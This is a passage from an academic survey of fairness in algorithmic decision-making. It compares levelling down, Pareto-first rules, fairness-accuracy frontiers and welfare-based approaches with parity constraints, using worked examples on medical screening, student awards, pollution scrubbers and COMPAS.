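Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods encourage it. These methods typically require some rate to be equal across groups and maximise accuracy within that constraint. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. Any common rate meets the requirement, so the developer gets whichever one gives the highest accuracy. If that rate is 80%, the model misses another 10% of the cancers in group A, even though finding more in group B didn't require missing any more in group A.

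Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". Few developers believe that only equality matters, but those who measure only the gap act as if they believed it. Besides the needless harm to patients in group A, Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for people and can stigmatise the group it is meant to help. It also does nothing about the disadvantages that equality law exists to remedy. They propose minimum rates instead. A hospital could require the model to find at least 85% of cancers in every group, which would improve detection in B and leave A at 90%.

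That works if the hospital can scan more people. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) consider the case where the number of scans is fixed. Group B can then get more scans only if group A gets fewer, so A's loss is no longer needless. Levelling down in this case means leaving scans unused. They also prove that doing as much as possible for the worst-off group ends in equality, because the hospital could otherwise move scans from a better-off group to the worst-off one.

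The proof assumes that more places always help the worst-off group. This is true of detection rates, because a group in which the model finds every cancer can't be the worst off. This assumption can fail for welfare, as in the example with 80 awards, where every student in B already has an award and B is still behind.

One reply on behalf of equality is that it has value in itself. Pluralist egalitarians, who think equality is one value among several, can say that withholding five awards makes things better in one respect even if it makes them worse overall. A penalty with a finite λ expresses this view quite well, but it justifies levelling down only if λ is large enough to make A's welfare count negatively. Mittelstadt and colleagues think most pluralists would reject levelling down for this reason.

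The other reply is that equality has indirect benefits. If wealthy patients have to use the same slow clinic as everyone else, they have a reason to press for a better one. Some goods are also competitive. If the students compete for the same investors, fewer awards for men may improve women's chances, and a welfare measure that omits this effect would wrongly class the rule as levelling down.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, cite an experiment by Fisman and co-authors in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less. So a planner who made the same choice would have some public support, though not a majority.

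### Efficiency first, parity second

Viviano and Bradic rule out levelling down by putting the two goals in a fixed order. The planner first discards every Pareto-dominated rule, then picks the remaining rule with the smallest disparity. A rule is Pareto-dominated if another available rule makes at least one group better off and neither group worse off. If the law forbids some rules, such as those that use gender, the planner removes them before starting.

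To find the rules that survive the first step, Viviano and Bradic use a result from welfare economics. These are the rules that maximise

αW_B + (1 − α)W_A

for some weight α between 0 and 1. Setting α to B's share of the population gives the rule with the highest total welfare. Raising it gives more weight to B, and running through all the values traces the frontier.

In the clinic example, this frontier contains every split from 100/0 to 0/100 that uses all 100 places and gives them to the people in each group who would gain most. The result of the second step depends on how disparity is measured. The clinic would choose the 50/50 split with the absolute gap in treatment rates, and roughly 44/56 with the gap in welfare per head. With a signed gap, it would give every place to B, as it did under a large enough signed penalty. Removing dominated rules doesn't prevent this, because moving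 a place from A to B always helps someone in B.

The weight α sets how much a gain for one group counts relative to a gain for the other. The search for the smallest gap determines α, whereas the planner has to choose λ beforehand, perhaps from a survey like the one about rides to court. In the clinic, every split from 60/40 to 0/100 is optimal when α is about 0.71, because the next place is worth 10 to someone in A and 4 to someone in B, and 0.71 × 4 is about equal to 0.29 × 10. The clinic therefore needs the second step to choose among these splits.

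Viviano and Bradic see this as an advantage, since planners don't have to defend a set of weights to the public. But the fixed order is also a strong value judgement. Once the dominated rules are removed, the planner accepts any loss of total welfare for the slightest reduction in the gap, as if λ were infinite. The clinic would choose an equal split even if the last ten people in group B each gained only 0.01 from their places.

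The order can also produce inconsistent choices. Take three rules:

| Rule | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 7 | 3 |

P beats Q because it is better for both groups. Neither Q nor R dominates the other, so Q beats R because it has the smaller gap, and R beats P for the same reason. Viviano and Bradic assume that the planner's preferences are transitive, which rules out such cycles, but their two conditions can create one. Their procedure removes Q and then picks R, but if P weren't available, it would pick Q. Adding P, which the procedure doesn't pick, therefore changes the choice from Q to R. This can't happen with a penalised objective, because each rule's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

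### Finding the rule from data

A real planner has to estimate how much each student would gain from the award. Viviano and Bradic combine a model of students' outcomes with a model of who received the award in the past, so that errors in one model matter less when the other is accurate. They then calculate the highest weighted welfare that any allowed rule achieves at each of about √n evenly spaced values of α, where n is the number of people in the data.

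The last step is to solve a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each student has a variable that is 1 if the rule gives that student an award and 0 otherwise. Each value of α also has a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 if the rule's weighted welfare at that value is within a small tolerance of the maximum. The software minimises the estimated disparity while requiring at least one of the α variables to be 1. This requirement keeps the rule on the frontier without having to list all the rules there, of which there could be infinitely many.

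Viviano and Bradic prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ,

disparity of the chosen rule − lowest disparity on the frontier ≤ C√(v/n) + C√(ln(2/γ)/n)

where v measures how flexible the allowed rules are and C is a constant. Four times as much data halves the limit. For the gap in treatment rates, when the rule may not use the protected trait, they also prove that no method can improve on this 1/√n rate in every case. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, though, so it can't show how close a planner with a few hundred students will get.

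### Awards for student entrepreneurs

Viviano and Bradic tried the method on Lyons and Zhang's data on a programme that trains North American undergraduates to start businesses. There were 335 finalists, of whom about 27% were women and 53% got a place. The outcome is whether a student was working in the startup after the programme ended. The programme didn't assign places at random, so Viviano and Bradic assume that the recorded characteristics, including a quality score for each finalist, account for how it chose among them.

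The researchers looked for rules that select at most 150 students by adding up weighted characteristics and applying a cut-off. One version used students' backgrounds, such as their major and years of entrepreneurship, and the other used their interview score. Both also used the rank of their school. The table shows the estimated share of women and men who would work in a startup under each rule:

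| Rule | Women / men, using background | Women / men, using interview score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare, may use gender | 37.6% / 27.2% | 35.1% / 23.5% |
| Highest total welfare, no gender | 28.8% / 28.5% | 30.7% / 23.8% |
| Same, and women must benefit at least as much as men | 33.1% / 26.5% | 30.7% / 23.8% |
| Pareto-first, least envy | 37.6% / 27.2% | 37.2% / 19.5% |
| Pareto-first, signed gap in selection rates | 43.2% / 22.4% | 37.4% / 18.0% |
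| Pareto-first, absolute gap in selection rates | 43.3% / 20.8% | 35.1% / 23.5% |

(Envy compares a group's expected outcome with what it would be if its members had the characteristics and award decisions of the other group.)

Among the rules that use students' backgrounds, the one in the third row is worse for both women and men than the one in the first. Viviano and Bradic warn about this kind of result, where a planner adds fairness constraints and everyone loses. Here, both groups lose only when the rule has to leave out gender and also meet the requirement on benefits. Adding the benefits requirement to a rule that already leaves out gender helps women and harms men, as one would expect.

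The Pareto-first rules avoid dominated outcomes, but they can noticeably reduce total welfare. When the rule uses background, minimising the absolute gap in selection rates lowers the overall share working in a startup from about 30.0% to 26.8%, or about 11 students out of 335. The procedure reports an α of 0.924 for this rule. Since women are only about a quarter of the finalists, this amounts to counting a gain for one woman as much as the same gain for 34 men. The true figure could be lower, because a range of weights can lead to the same rule. In the interview version, for instance, weights of 0.266 and 0.487 give identical results. Still, a planner explaining this award rule might find a weight of 34 harder to defend than a moderate λ.

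The estimates for women are also uncertain. Only 89 of the finalists were women, so the rise from 37.6% to 43.3% amounts to five people. Viviano and Bradic report no margins of error for these figures, and they chose and evaluated the rules using the same students.

In a simulation based on the same data, they compared their method with one that maximises total welfare under a limit on the gap in selection rates. Over 500 simulated samples, their method led to higher welfare for women, lower welfare for men and a smaller gap on average. But they measured the gap with its sign, so a smaller value doesn't show that their method comes closer to parity.

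### When parity means that both groups lose

Removing dominated rules first matters only if the planner would otherwise pick one. Liang and colleagues work out when a planner who cares about parity would pick a dominated rule. They measure each group's welfare by its error rate, or any other average loss, and disparity by the absolute difference between the two groups' losses. Their planners can weigh accuracy and fairness in any way, as long as they prefer a rule with lower errors in both groups and a smaller gap.

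The choice of rule depends on the inputs it uses. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, and group-skewed if one group has the lower error under both groups' best rules.

With balanced inputs, no planner of this kind needs a rule that is worse for both groups. Along the frontier from A's best rule to B's, the gap starts in A's favour and ends in B's, so a rule somewhere in between achieves parity without wasting any accuracy. Inputs can be balanced when the same information means different things in different groups. In Liang and colleagues' example, frequent changes of address may be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions.

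Their example of skewed inputs is a score that is either 0 or 1. In both groups, half the people have Y = 1, and the most accurate rule is to predict Y = 1 whenever the score is 1. This rule is wrong for a quarter of group A and a third of group B, because the score is less informative about B. Suppose the planner now ignores the score for a random share t of people and tosses a coin for them instead. The error rates become

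A: 1/4 + t/4, B: 1/3 + t/6

and the gap is (1 − t)/12. If the rule can't tell the groups apart, this is the only way to narrow it. Halving the gap raises the error rates to 37.5% and about 41.7%. Closing it means ignoring the score altogether, with an error rate of 50% in both groups.

If the groups are the same size, the average error rises by 2.5 percentage points for each point taken off the gap. A planner with λ above 2.5 would therefore discard the score, and one with a lower λ would keep it and accept the gap. Viviano and Bradic's planner would always keep the score.

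The planner can do better with a rule that uses people's groups. It could ignore the score for a third of group A only, which raises A's error rate to a third and leaves B's unchanged. This closes the gap with much less damage, but it is still levelling down, since nobody in B gains. Liang and colleagues show that this is typical when the planner can use group membership and doesn't have to ration places. The worse-off group then has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, so the planner can reduce the gap only by serving the better-off group less well.

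In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2020) found the same conflict in a common way of training classifiers under a fairness limit. Tightening the limit can lower the welfare of both groups, so a developer who always chooses the classifier with the smaller gap will sometimes choose one that is worse for both groups.

When inputs are skewed, it may be better to improve the information than to argue about λ. In the example, a second score that was informative about group B could balance the inputs and remove any reason to harm both groups. Removing information is riskier. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who can blur or ban inputs while someone else chooses the most accurate rule. If the rule may use group membership, banning any other input that would affect decisions leaves the regulator worse off, however much they care about parity. They argue that when a college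 may consider group membership, ignoring test scores gives up information that even a strongly egalitarian regulator could use. If the college may not consider group membership, banning test scores can make sense for some regulators.

### Checking an existing algorithm

An organisation that already has an algorithm may want to know whether it could be fairer without being less accurate. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, turn Liang and colleagues' theory into statistical tests of this. They estimate the set of all pairs of error rates that algorithms could achieve with the available inputs. The set is convex, so they can describe it by how far it extends in each direction. An algorithm's error rates are on the edge of the set if they reach the limit in at least one direction. The frontier is the part of the edge between the points where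 each group's error rate is lowest. If the inputs are skewed, it continues to the point with the smallest gap between the groups' error rates.

Like Wilms and Heitz's frontier, the tests could help in discrimination cases. In the United States, a rejected job applicant can win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's business need with less disparate impact. Rejecting the hypothesis that the employer's algorithm is on the frontier would be evidence that such a practice exists. Failing to reject it wouldn't prove that the algorithm is on the frontier, since the sample may be too small. Liu and Molinari also estimate the distance from the algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier, with a margin of error. With skewed inputs, though, both groups may do worse at the fairest point, so an organisation shouldn't treat a short distance as a goal in itself.

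### Preprocessing: programmes for unemployed people

More recent work on choosing treatments has mostly moved away from penalties. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, change the data instead. They adjust people's characteristics so that these no longer depend on a protected trait, then fit a policy tree, which assigns programmes through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They then translate the tree back into the original characteristics so that caseworkers can read it. For example, if the adjustment replaced earnings with each person's rank within their sex, a cut-off at the middle rank would translate into different earnings cut-offs for women and men.

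Aiming for equal access can conflict with Pareto efficiency even when places are plentiful. Bearth and colleagues describe a case where women benefit more from vocational training and men from computer courses. Suppose the course that suits a person better raises their chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points, and the other raises it by 4. Sending everyone to the course that suits them better gives both groups 10 points but completely segregates the courses by sex. Sending half of each group to each course gives both groups an average of 7 points. Viviano and Bradic's planner would never accept the second plan, because both groups do better under the first, whereas Bearth and colleagues explicitly allow a group to lose some welfare for the sake of fairness.

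Using Swiss records on unemployed people, Bearth and colleagues report a substantial improvement in fairness with a minor reduction in average employment chances. The people who gained and those who lost were mainly people with weaker ties to the labour market. The reform would therefore shift help between people who were already struggling, rather than to them from people with better prospects.

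### Fairness first, welfare second

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, reverse Viviano and Bradic's order by first restricting the choice to the fairest rules and then picking the one with the highest value. Their two measures of fairness both compare people with the same characteristics who belong to different groups. Action fairness requires these people to have the same chance of treatment, and outcome fairness requires them to have the same expected outcome.

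Often no rule can give both groups the same chance of an award and also make their average outcomes equal. Suppose that, among students with the same record, women do 10 points worse than men without an award and 5 points better with one. Giving awards to two thirds of each group makes their average outcomes equal, because ⅔ × 5 = ⅓ × 10. If women did worse both with and without an award, giving both groups the same chance of one could not close the gap. Bian and colleagues prove that a rule satisfying both conditions exists only if neither group does better both with and without the treatment.

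When there is no such rule, they look for rules that no other rule beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Minimising a weighted sum of the two measures would miss some of these where the frontier has a dent, as it did for the clinic with three options. In their example, three rules have disparities of (0, 0.70), (0.40, 0.66) and (1, 0.50), and no weighted sum selects the second. They therefore minimise the larger of the two weighted disparities. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.28 for the first rule, 0.264 for the second and 0.60 for the third, so they choose the second.

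Bian and colleagues tested the method on the same 335 students, with at most 179 places. Their value is the expected rate of working in a startup:

| Rule | Value | Action disparity | Outcome disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Bian and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Pareto-first, action disparity | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Pareto-first, outcome disparity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

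Their rule keeps nearly all of the value and removes most of the action disparity. But the rule in the third row is fairer on both measures, so theirs can't be among the fairest rules by their own definition. This is probably because the method allows a tolerance for sampling error. For another dataset they set it at 2√(ln n / n), which would be 0.26 for 335 students, larger than the differences in disparity between these two rules. Much of the good result probably comes from this tolerance, which in effect lets the method trade a little fairness for a lot of value, as a penalty would.

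The other dataset covers 18,276 customers of Belgian motor insurance, and the decision is whether to class a customer as high-risk. Compared with the rule that maximised the insurer's value, Bian and colleagues' rule reduced action disparity from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome disparity from 1.14 to 0.18, but it also reduced value from −9.38 to −10.16. The data contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and made them depend partly on gender. The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about Belgian insurers.

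### Scrubbers for power plants

*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* extends Viviano and Bradic's method to air pollution and adds a limit on spending. A planner decides which of 459 American coal-fired power plants should get a scrubber, a device that removes at least 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a plant's emissions. Wind carries pollution over long distances, so one scrubber affects many communities, and the planner can't treat rich and poor areas separately.

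The researchers used a model of how pollution travels to link the plants to 35,036 ZIP codes, and measured mortality in 2005 from 2,213,471 Medicare records. They counted a ZIP code as high-poverty if it was in the top quarter for the share of Medicare enrollees who also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They estimated that 99% of the scrubbers would reduce deaths, but that high-poverty areas would benefit less than others.

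Scrubbers for every plant would cost about $48.8 billion. Starting from scratch, the method found no fair and efficient plan with a budget of 10% of that amount, but found one with 12%, or about $5.9 billion. When it had to keep the scrubbers that existed in 2005, it found none until the budget reached 30%, or about $14.6 billion. At any given budget, the fair plans reduced mortality by less than the plans that maximised total welfare.

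These budget thresholds need careful reading, because however small the budget, there is always at least one affordable plan that no other affordable plan dominates, and therefore a fairest one. As printed, the program compares each plan, within a tolerance, with the best that could be achieved without a budget, which may be why it finds no plan when the budget is small. The researchers also remark that reaching fairness means treating less. If this means leaving money unspent when nearly every scrubber would save lives, the tolerance has allowed the kind of levelling down that the method was supposed to exclude.

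In a further analysis, the researchers required that areas with less poverty do at least as well as they would under the plan that maximises total welfare with 20% of the full budget. A fair plan that met this guarantee needed at least 30% of the full budget. When the guarantee was raised to what those areas would get from a 50% budget, a fair plan needed at least 60%. The gap was also wider with the guarantee than under the fair plan without it, most clearly when the guarantee was set at the 50% level.

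## Treating two groups of patients: when welfare and parity disagree about what is fair

A planner who dislikes inequality can subtract a penalty for it from total welfare. Economists usually build the dislike into the welfare functional instead, by giving more weight to gains that go to people who are worse off. Liang and Lu use a small medical example to show that the two approaches can disagree completely about which rule to choose.

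### One observable trait

A doctor has to decide whom to treat in two groups of equal size, called 0 and 1. A share δ of group 1 and a share 1 − δ of group 0 need treatment. Let δ be 0.8, so these shares are 80% and 20%. The doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to, so a rule consists of two probabilities, q₁ for treating a patient from group 1 and q₀ for treating one from group 0. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision suits their condition and 0 if it doesn't.

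Treating everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 is the right decision for 80% of the patients in each group. Both groups have an expected utility of 0.8, and no rule gives either group more.

This rule violates equalised odds by the largest possible margin. Since the doctor can't tell who needs treatment within a group, q₁ is both the true positive rate and the false positive rate for group 1, and q₀ is both for group 0. Equalised odds therefore requires the doctor to treat both groups with the same probability q. Expected utility is then 0.2 + 0.6q in group 1 and 0.8 − 0.6q in group 0, so the average is 0.5 for any q.

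Liang and Lu point out that loosening the constraint doesn't end the disagreement, because any limit below 1 on the gap still rules out the doctor's best rule. A designer who instead uses a penalty subtracts λ times the gap from average utility, which is 0.5 + 0.3(q₁ − q₀). The designer then keeps the welfare-maximising rule if λ is below 0.3 and switches to full parity if λ is above 0.3.

The conflict depends on the doctor having poor information and on the assumption that both errors are equally bad. If a test revealed who needed treatment, the doctor could satisfy equalised odds and give both groups a utility of 1, although treatment rates would still differ by 0.6. If the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is more than four times the harm of treating one who doesn't, treating group 0 is worthwhile too (0.2 × benefit exceeds 0.8 × harm), and treating everyone satisfies equalised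 odds. The cut-off in the kidney disease study implied a benefit-to-harm ratio of about 5.7, so a doctor with those values would see no conflict.

### Why a planner who hates inequality dislikes parity more

The welfare approach comes from a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose how to organise society before they know who they will be. Someone behind this "veil of ignorance" who fears ending up in the worse-off group will want the groups to be more equal. Liang and Lu express this as maximising

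Σ p_g φ(U_g)

where p_g is a group's share of the population, U_g its expected utility, and φ an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's average. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, a gain is worth more to a group that has less. In the limit of extreme aversion to risk, only the worst-off group counts, as Rawls proposed.

A well-known family of such functions, called alpha fairness, has a single parameter α for how much the planner dislikes inequality. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a version that is easy to read, because its result is in units of utility. For two equal groups it is

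((U₀^(1−α) + U₁^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α))

This is the utility that would be just as good, in the planner's eyes, if both groups had it. At α = 0 it is the average. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which economists associate with John Nash's theory of bargaining, and as α grows it approaches the lower of the two utilities. For the patients it gives:

| Rule | Utility of group 1 / group 0 | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 | Worst-off group only |
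|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Treat everyone | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Treating everyone satisfies equalised odds, but it leaves group 0 with a utility of 0.2 because most of its members get a treatment they don't need. A planner who cares only about the average loses 0.3 by adopting this rule, and one who cares only about the worst-off group loses 0.6.

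Liang and Lu conclude that the disagreement grows as a planner cares more about fairness. This is true of every parity rule except the coin toss, which treats the groups so evenly that all planners lose the same 0.3. But equalised odds doesn't favour the coin toss, because a designer who counts both errors equally finds every q equally accurate, and one who worries even slightly more about missed patients will treat everyone.

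### What the theorem proves

Liang and Lu then show that this disagreement extends beyond this example. They consider two kinds of designer. One maximises any measure of accuracy subject to equalised odds, equal true positive rates alone, equal false positive rates alone, or demographic parity. The other maximises Σ p_g φ(U_g), with any increasing concave φ and any utility function for which the best decision isn't the same for everybody. For any designer of the first kind and any of the second, there is some population for which they choose differently.

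The proof reuses the case in which the doctor sees only group membership. If δ is close enough to 1, the welfare designer treats group 1 and not group 0, while all four parity conditions require equal treatment rates.

A single population on which the designers disagree, however unusual, is enough to separate the two approaches, so the theorem doesn't show that they usually disagree. The proof uses a population with almost no information about individuals. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, both designers could choose to treat everyone. Liang and Lu note that the result still holds when φ isn't concave, so it doesn't depend on inequality aversion. The theorem does rule out a general defence of parity constraints as the choice of someone behind the veil of ignorance. Liang and Lu infer only that the constraints need some other justification, not that they are misguided.

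### Concave welfare as a penalty

In symbols, the template into which Liang and Lu fit both approaches is

φ(E[v(D, Y)]) − h(P)

Here v is the welfare or accuracy of decision D for a person of type Y, and P is the joint distribution of people's characteristics, groups and decisions. The unfairness measure h is never negative, and it is zero if everything is distributed identically in every group. Concave social welfare corresponds to

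h = φ(Σ p_g U_g) − Σ p_g φ(U_g)

which is the value of giving everyone the average minus the value of what the groups actually have.

Suppose two equal groups have utilities of 1 and 3, and φ is the square root. The average is 2, so h = √2 − (√1 + √3)/2 = 1.414 − 1.366 = 0.048. If both groups had 2, h would be zero, so the planner prefers that to 1 and 3. The planner would be as happy with 1 and 3 as with about 1.87 for each group, because the square root of 1.87 is about 1.366. The planner would therefore give up about 0.13 of average utility to remove the gap, which is a larger number than h because it is measured in units of utility.

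For two equal groups with average utility m and a small gap D between them, the planner would give up roughly αD²/(8m). (The square root has α = ½, which gives 0.125 here.) Concave welfare therefore acts much like a squared penalty on the gap in group welfare, with a weight that falls as people become better off. Unlike a penalty with a large λ, it never leads to levelling down, because φ always rises with each group's utility.

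For the patients, this h and a parity penalty rank the rules in opposite order. The rule that treats only group 1 has an h of zero and the largest possible gap in treatment rates. The rule that treats everyone has no gap, but its h is 0.036.

Wilms and Heitz trace this kind of difference to assumptions about what people get from a decision. Suppose each treated person gets a utility of 1 and each untreated person 0, whatever their condition, which describes cash better than medical treatment. Then a group's expected utility is its treatment rate, so equal expected utility across groups is demographic parity.

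### Extra weight for one group

A planner can also favour a group directly by giving its outcomes more weight. Rosenfeld and Xu mention affirmative action as one use of welfare weights. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the outcomes of each group by a fixed weight ψ. The best rule then ranks people by weighted predicted outcome and admits them until the places run out. If the disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.5 and everyone else has a weight of 1, a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone else corresponds to a cut-off of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group. This adjustment is proportional to the predicted outcome, whereas the penalty on detention rates shifted every score in a group by the same amount.

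Fixed weights and concave functions allocate the clinic's 100 places very differently. With a fixed weight, B gets every place once a gain for B counts for more than 2.5 times the same gain for A, because the weight doesn't shrink as B catches up.

Under alpha fairness, applied to each group's average welfare, an extra place for B counts for less as B's average welfare rises and A's falls. The clinic chooses the 60/40 split for values of α from about 0.5 to 2, the 55/45 split at about 2.9 and the even split at about 5.3. However large α becomes, the clinic never gives B more places than it has at the split, near 44/56, where both groups have the same average welfare.

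### Keeping fairness out of the prediction

Economists have argued for the welfare approach partly because it leaves the prediction model alone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) write in *Algorithmic Fairness*, "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." A college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group should predict everyone's performance as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then lower the cut-off for that group. In their data on college admissions, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. Hiding race makes the ranking within each group less accurate, so the college admits weaker students from the group it wants to help.

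Rambachan and colleagues extend this to biased data, in a result they call "equity irrelevance". Suppose an employer has only performance reviews to learn from, and managers have underrated women by half a point. An employer who knows this should still train a model to predict the reviews accurately, then add half a point to its predictions for women. The planner should ignore the reviews only if they contain no information about real productivity. How much the planner cares about women's employment affects the cut-offs but not how the model is trained.

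They object that researchers impose fairness constraints on the algorithm without deriving them from what happens to people. A prediction that satisfies such a constraint can still lead to unequal outcomes.

If equity irrelevance holds, the prejudice remover and its successors put the penalty in the wrong place. But the result assumes the planner may set a separate cut-off for each group. A court that may not use race can't do this, and Menon and Williamson showed that its best rule depends on how likely each record is to belong to a Black defendant, which the court must also predict. The result also assumes a flexible enough model and enough data to capture every pattern. Rambachan and colleagues themselves name a further assumption, that society agrees on the outcome. They cite a health care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of caring for patients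 instead of their health.

Some of these economists include parity in welfare. According to Rambachan and colleagues, the 2018 paper's welfare function depends directly on both performance and the share of admitted students who come from the disadvantaged group, whereas their own counts only outcomes. A college can therefore accept the argument about prediction and still give up some performance for parity when it sets its cut-offs.

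### Fairer decisions, less welfare

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) raise the more basic objection that many fairness measures legitimise inequalities based on merit and leave out inequality outside the algorithm and within groups. Under these measures, a decision maker is fair if they treat people of equal "merit" equally, where merit means whatever the decision maker wants, such as profitable workers. An employer who predicts productivity perfectly and maximises profit is therefore fair by definition.

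They illustrate the second objection with the end of a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. Half the people in each group are productive. Members of the advantaged group start with 1 unit of welfare and the others with 0, and a job adds 1 unit. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone in the disadvantaged group and the productive half of the other, so everyone ends up with 1 or 2 units. Without it, the employer hires only the productive people in each group, which makes hiring fair by the measure of equal predictive value. But the unproductive half of the disadvantaged group falls from 1 unit to 0, and the variance of welfare rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

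In another example, an employer pays 0.7 for each worker. Productivity is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in one group and equally likely to be 1 or 2 in the other. The employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1, so the average productivity of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. If the law requires equal averages, the employer dismisses the less productive half of the second group, and nobody gains.

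This outcome depends on the wage. The employer could also equalise the averages, at 1.5, by hiring the people in the first group whose productivity is 0. At a wage of 0.7 this loses slightly more profit (0.0875 per applicant instead of 0.075). If the wage were below two thirds, it would lose less, and the same law would create jobs. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) reports that the effect of a parity requirement on welfare can be ambiguous in pricing too. When a seller's demand model has to be equally accurate for both groups, there can be two best solutions. Demanding more fairness steadily raises consumer surplus and total welfare under one and steadily lowers both under the other.

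Kasy and Abebe also tried their argument on the COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. The first, an "affirmative action" version, lowers Black defendants' scores and raises White defendants' scores by one point each. The second, perfect prediction, gives a 10 to everyone who reoffended and a 1 to everyone else.

| Scores | Reoffending among those scored above 4, Black / White | Average days in jail, Black / White | Spread of jail time (interquartile range, days) |
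|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Going from the adjusted scores to the actual ones brings the reoffending rates closer together, which is fairer by this measure, but nearly doubles the racial gap in jail time. Perfect prediction provides weaker evidence because it hardly changes the racial gap, and the wider spread may come from giving everybody an extreme score. All the jail times are estimates that assume the recorded characteristics capture everything else that affects both scores and time in jail. Jail time is only part of welfare because it leaves out the crimes that detention prevents.

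Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, proves that equalised odds and equal predictive value both nearly hold whenever decisions nearly match merit. Demographic parity (equal treatment rates) need not hold, because merit may differ between groups. The criticism that fairness measures encode the employer's interests therefore doesn't apply to a penalty on the gap in treatment rates, but such a penalty still ignores inequality within groups and outside the algorithm.

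Kasy and Abebe propose working backwards from a decision rule to the welfare weights that would make it optimal, and treating these weights as a measure of social power. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) addresses a similar question. When the doctor treats everyone, treatment lowers the average utility of group 0 by 0.6, so no positive weight on that group can justify treating it. The decisions alone can't show whether the doctor is disregarding group 0, thinks missed patients matter more than the utilities imply, or values equal treatment for its own sake.

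### Welfare without protected groups

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, would drop the groups and apply a welfare function such as alpha fairness to individuals. They argue that parity measures record only whether someone was selected, not how much they benefited. Using parity also requires the designer to choose which groups to protect and which measure to use, and often to label in advance who deserves selection. Chen and Hooker also say that parity offers no principle for balancing equity against efficiency. A welfare function makes the balance explicit, but somebody still has to choose α, which is no easier than choosing λ.

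An alternative parameter, Δ, may be easier to explain. The planner gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. With two people, the planner helps the worse-off one when their utilities differ by less than Δ, and otherwise maximises the total.

Chen and Hooker tested the approach on German credit data. An ordinary logistic regression approved 82% of older applicants and 70% of younger ones. Adding a welfare term to the training objective narrowed the gap, with a small loss of accuracy. But the test is weak evidence for welfare functions, because the plain sum of utilities also narrowed the gap once its weight was large. With the utilities they assigned, that sum is equivalent to accuracy and includes no penalty for inequality. They also gave a utility of 0 to bad borrowers who get a loan. The α = 1 version takes the logarithm of utility, and the logarithm of 0 is minus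 infinity, so that version could not have worked exactly as printed.

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask when maximising welfare leads to parity. Their planner gives a fixed number of places to the people whose selection adds most to alpha-fair welfare, and the protected group starts out worse off. The protected group's selection rate rises with α, so maximising welfare produces demographic parity only if α happens to take the value at which the two groups' rates are equal. At that value, the last person selected from each group adds the same amount to welfare. A higher α gives the protected group more places than parity would. In a scenario where selection would harm a third of the protected group, for example through loan defaults that cost borrowers their homes, the group's selection rate never exceeds two thirds.

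More recent work also favours methods that don't use groups. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a criterion by Fan, Qi and Xu that maximises the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population. Applied to the worst-off half of the patients, it gives 0.6 for treating group 1 only and 0 for any parity rule, because every parity rule makes the wrong decision for half of all patients. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies people who compete for limited ways to overturn an algorithm's decision. Replacing the sum of their utilities with a concave function considerably raised the lowest utility and hardly reduced the total, without quotas.

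### Reasons to keep a parity term

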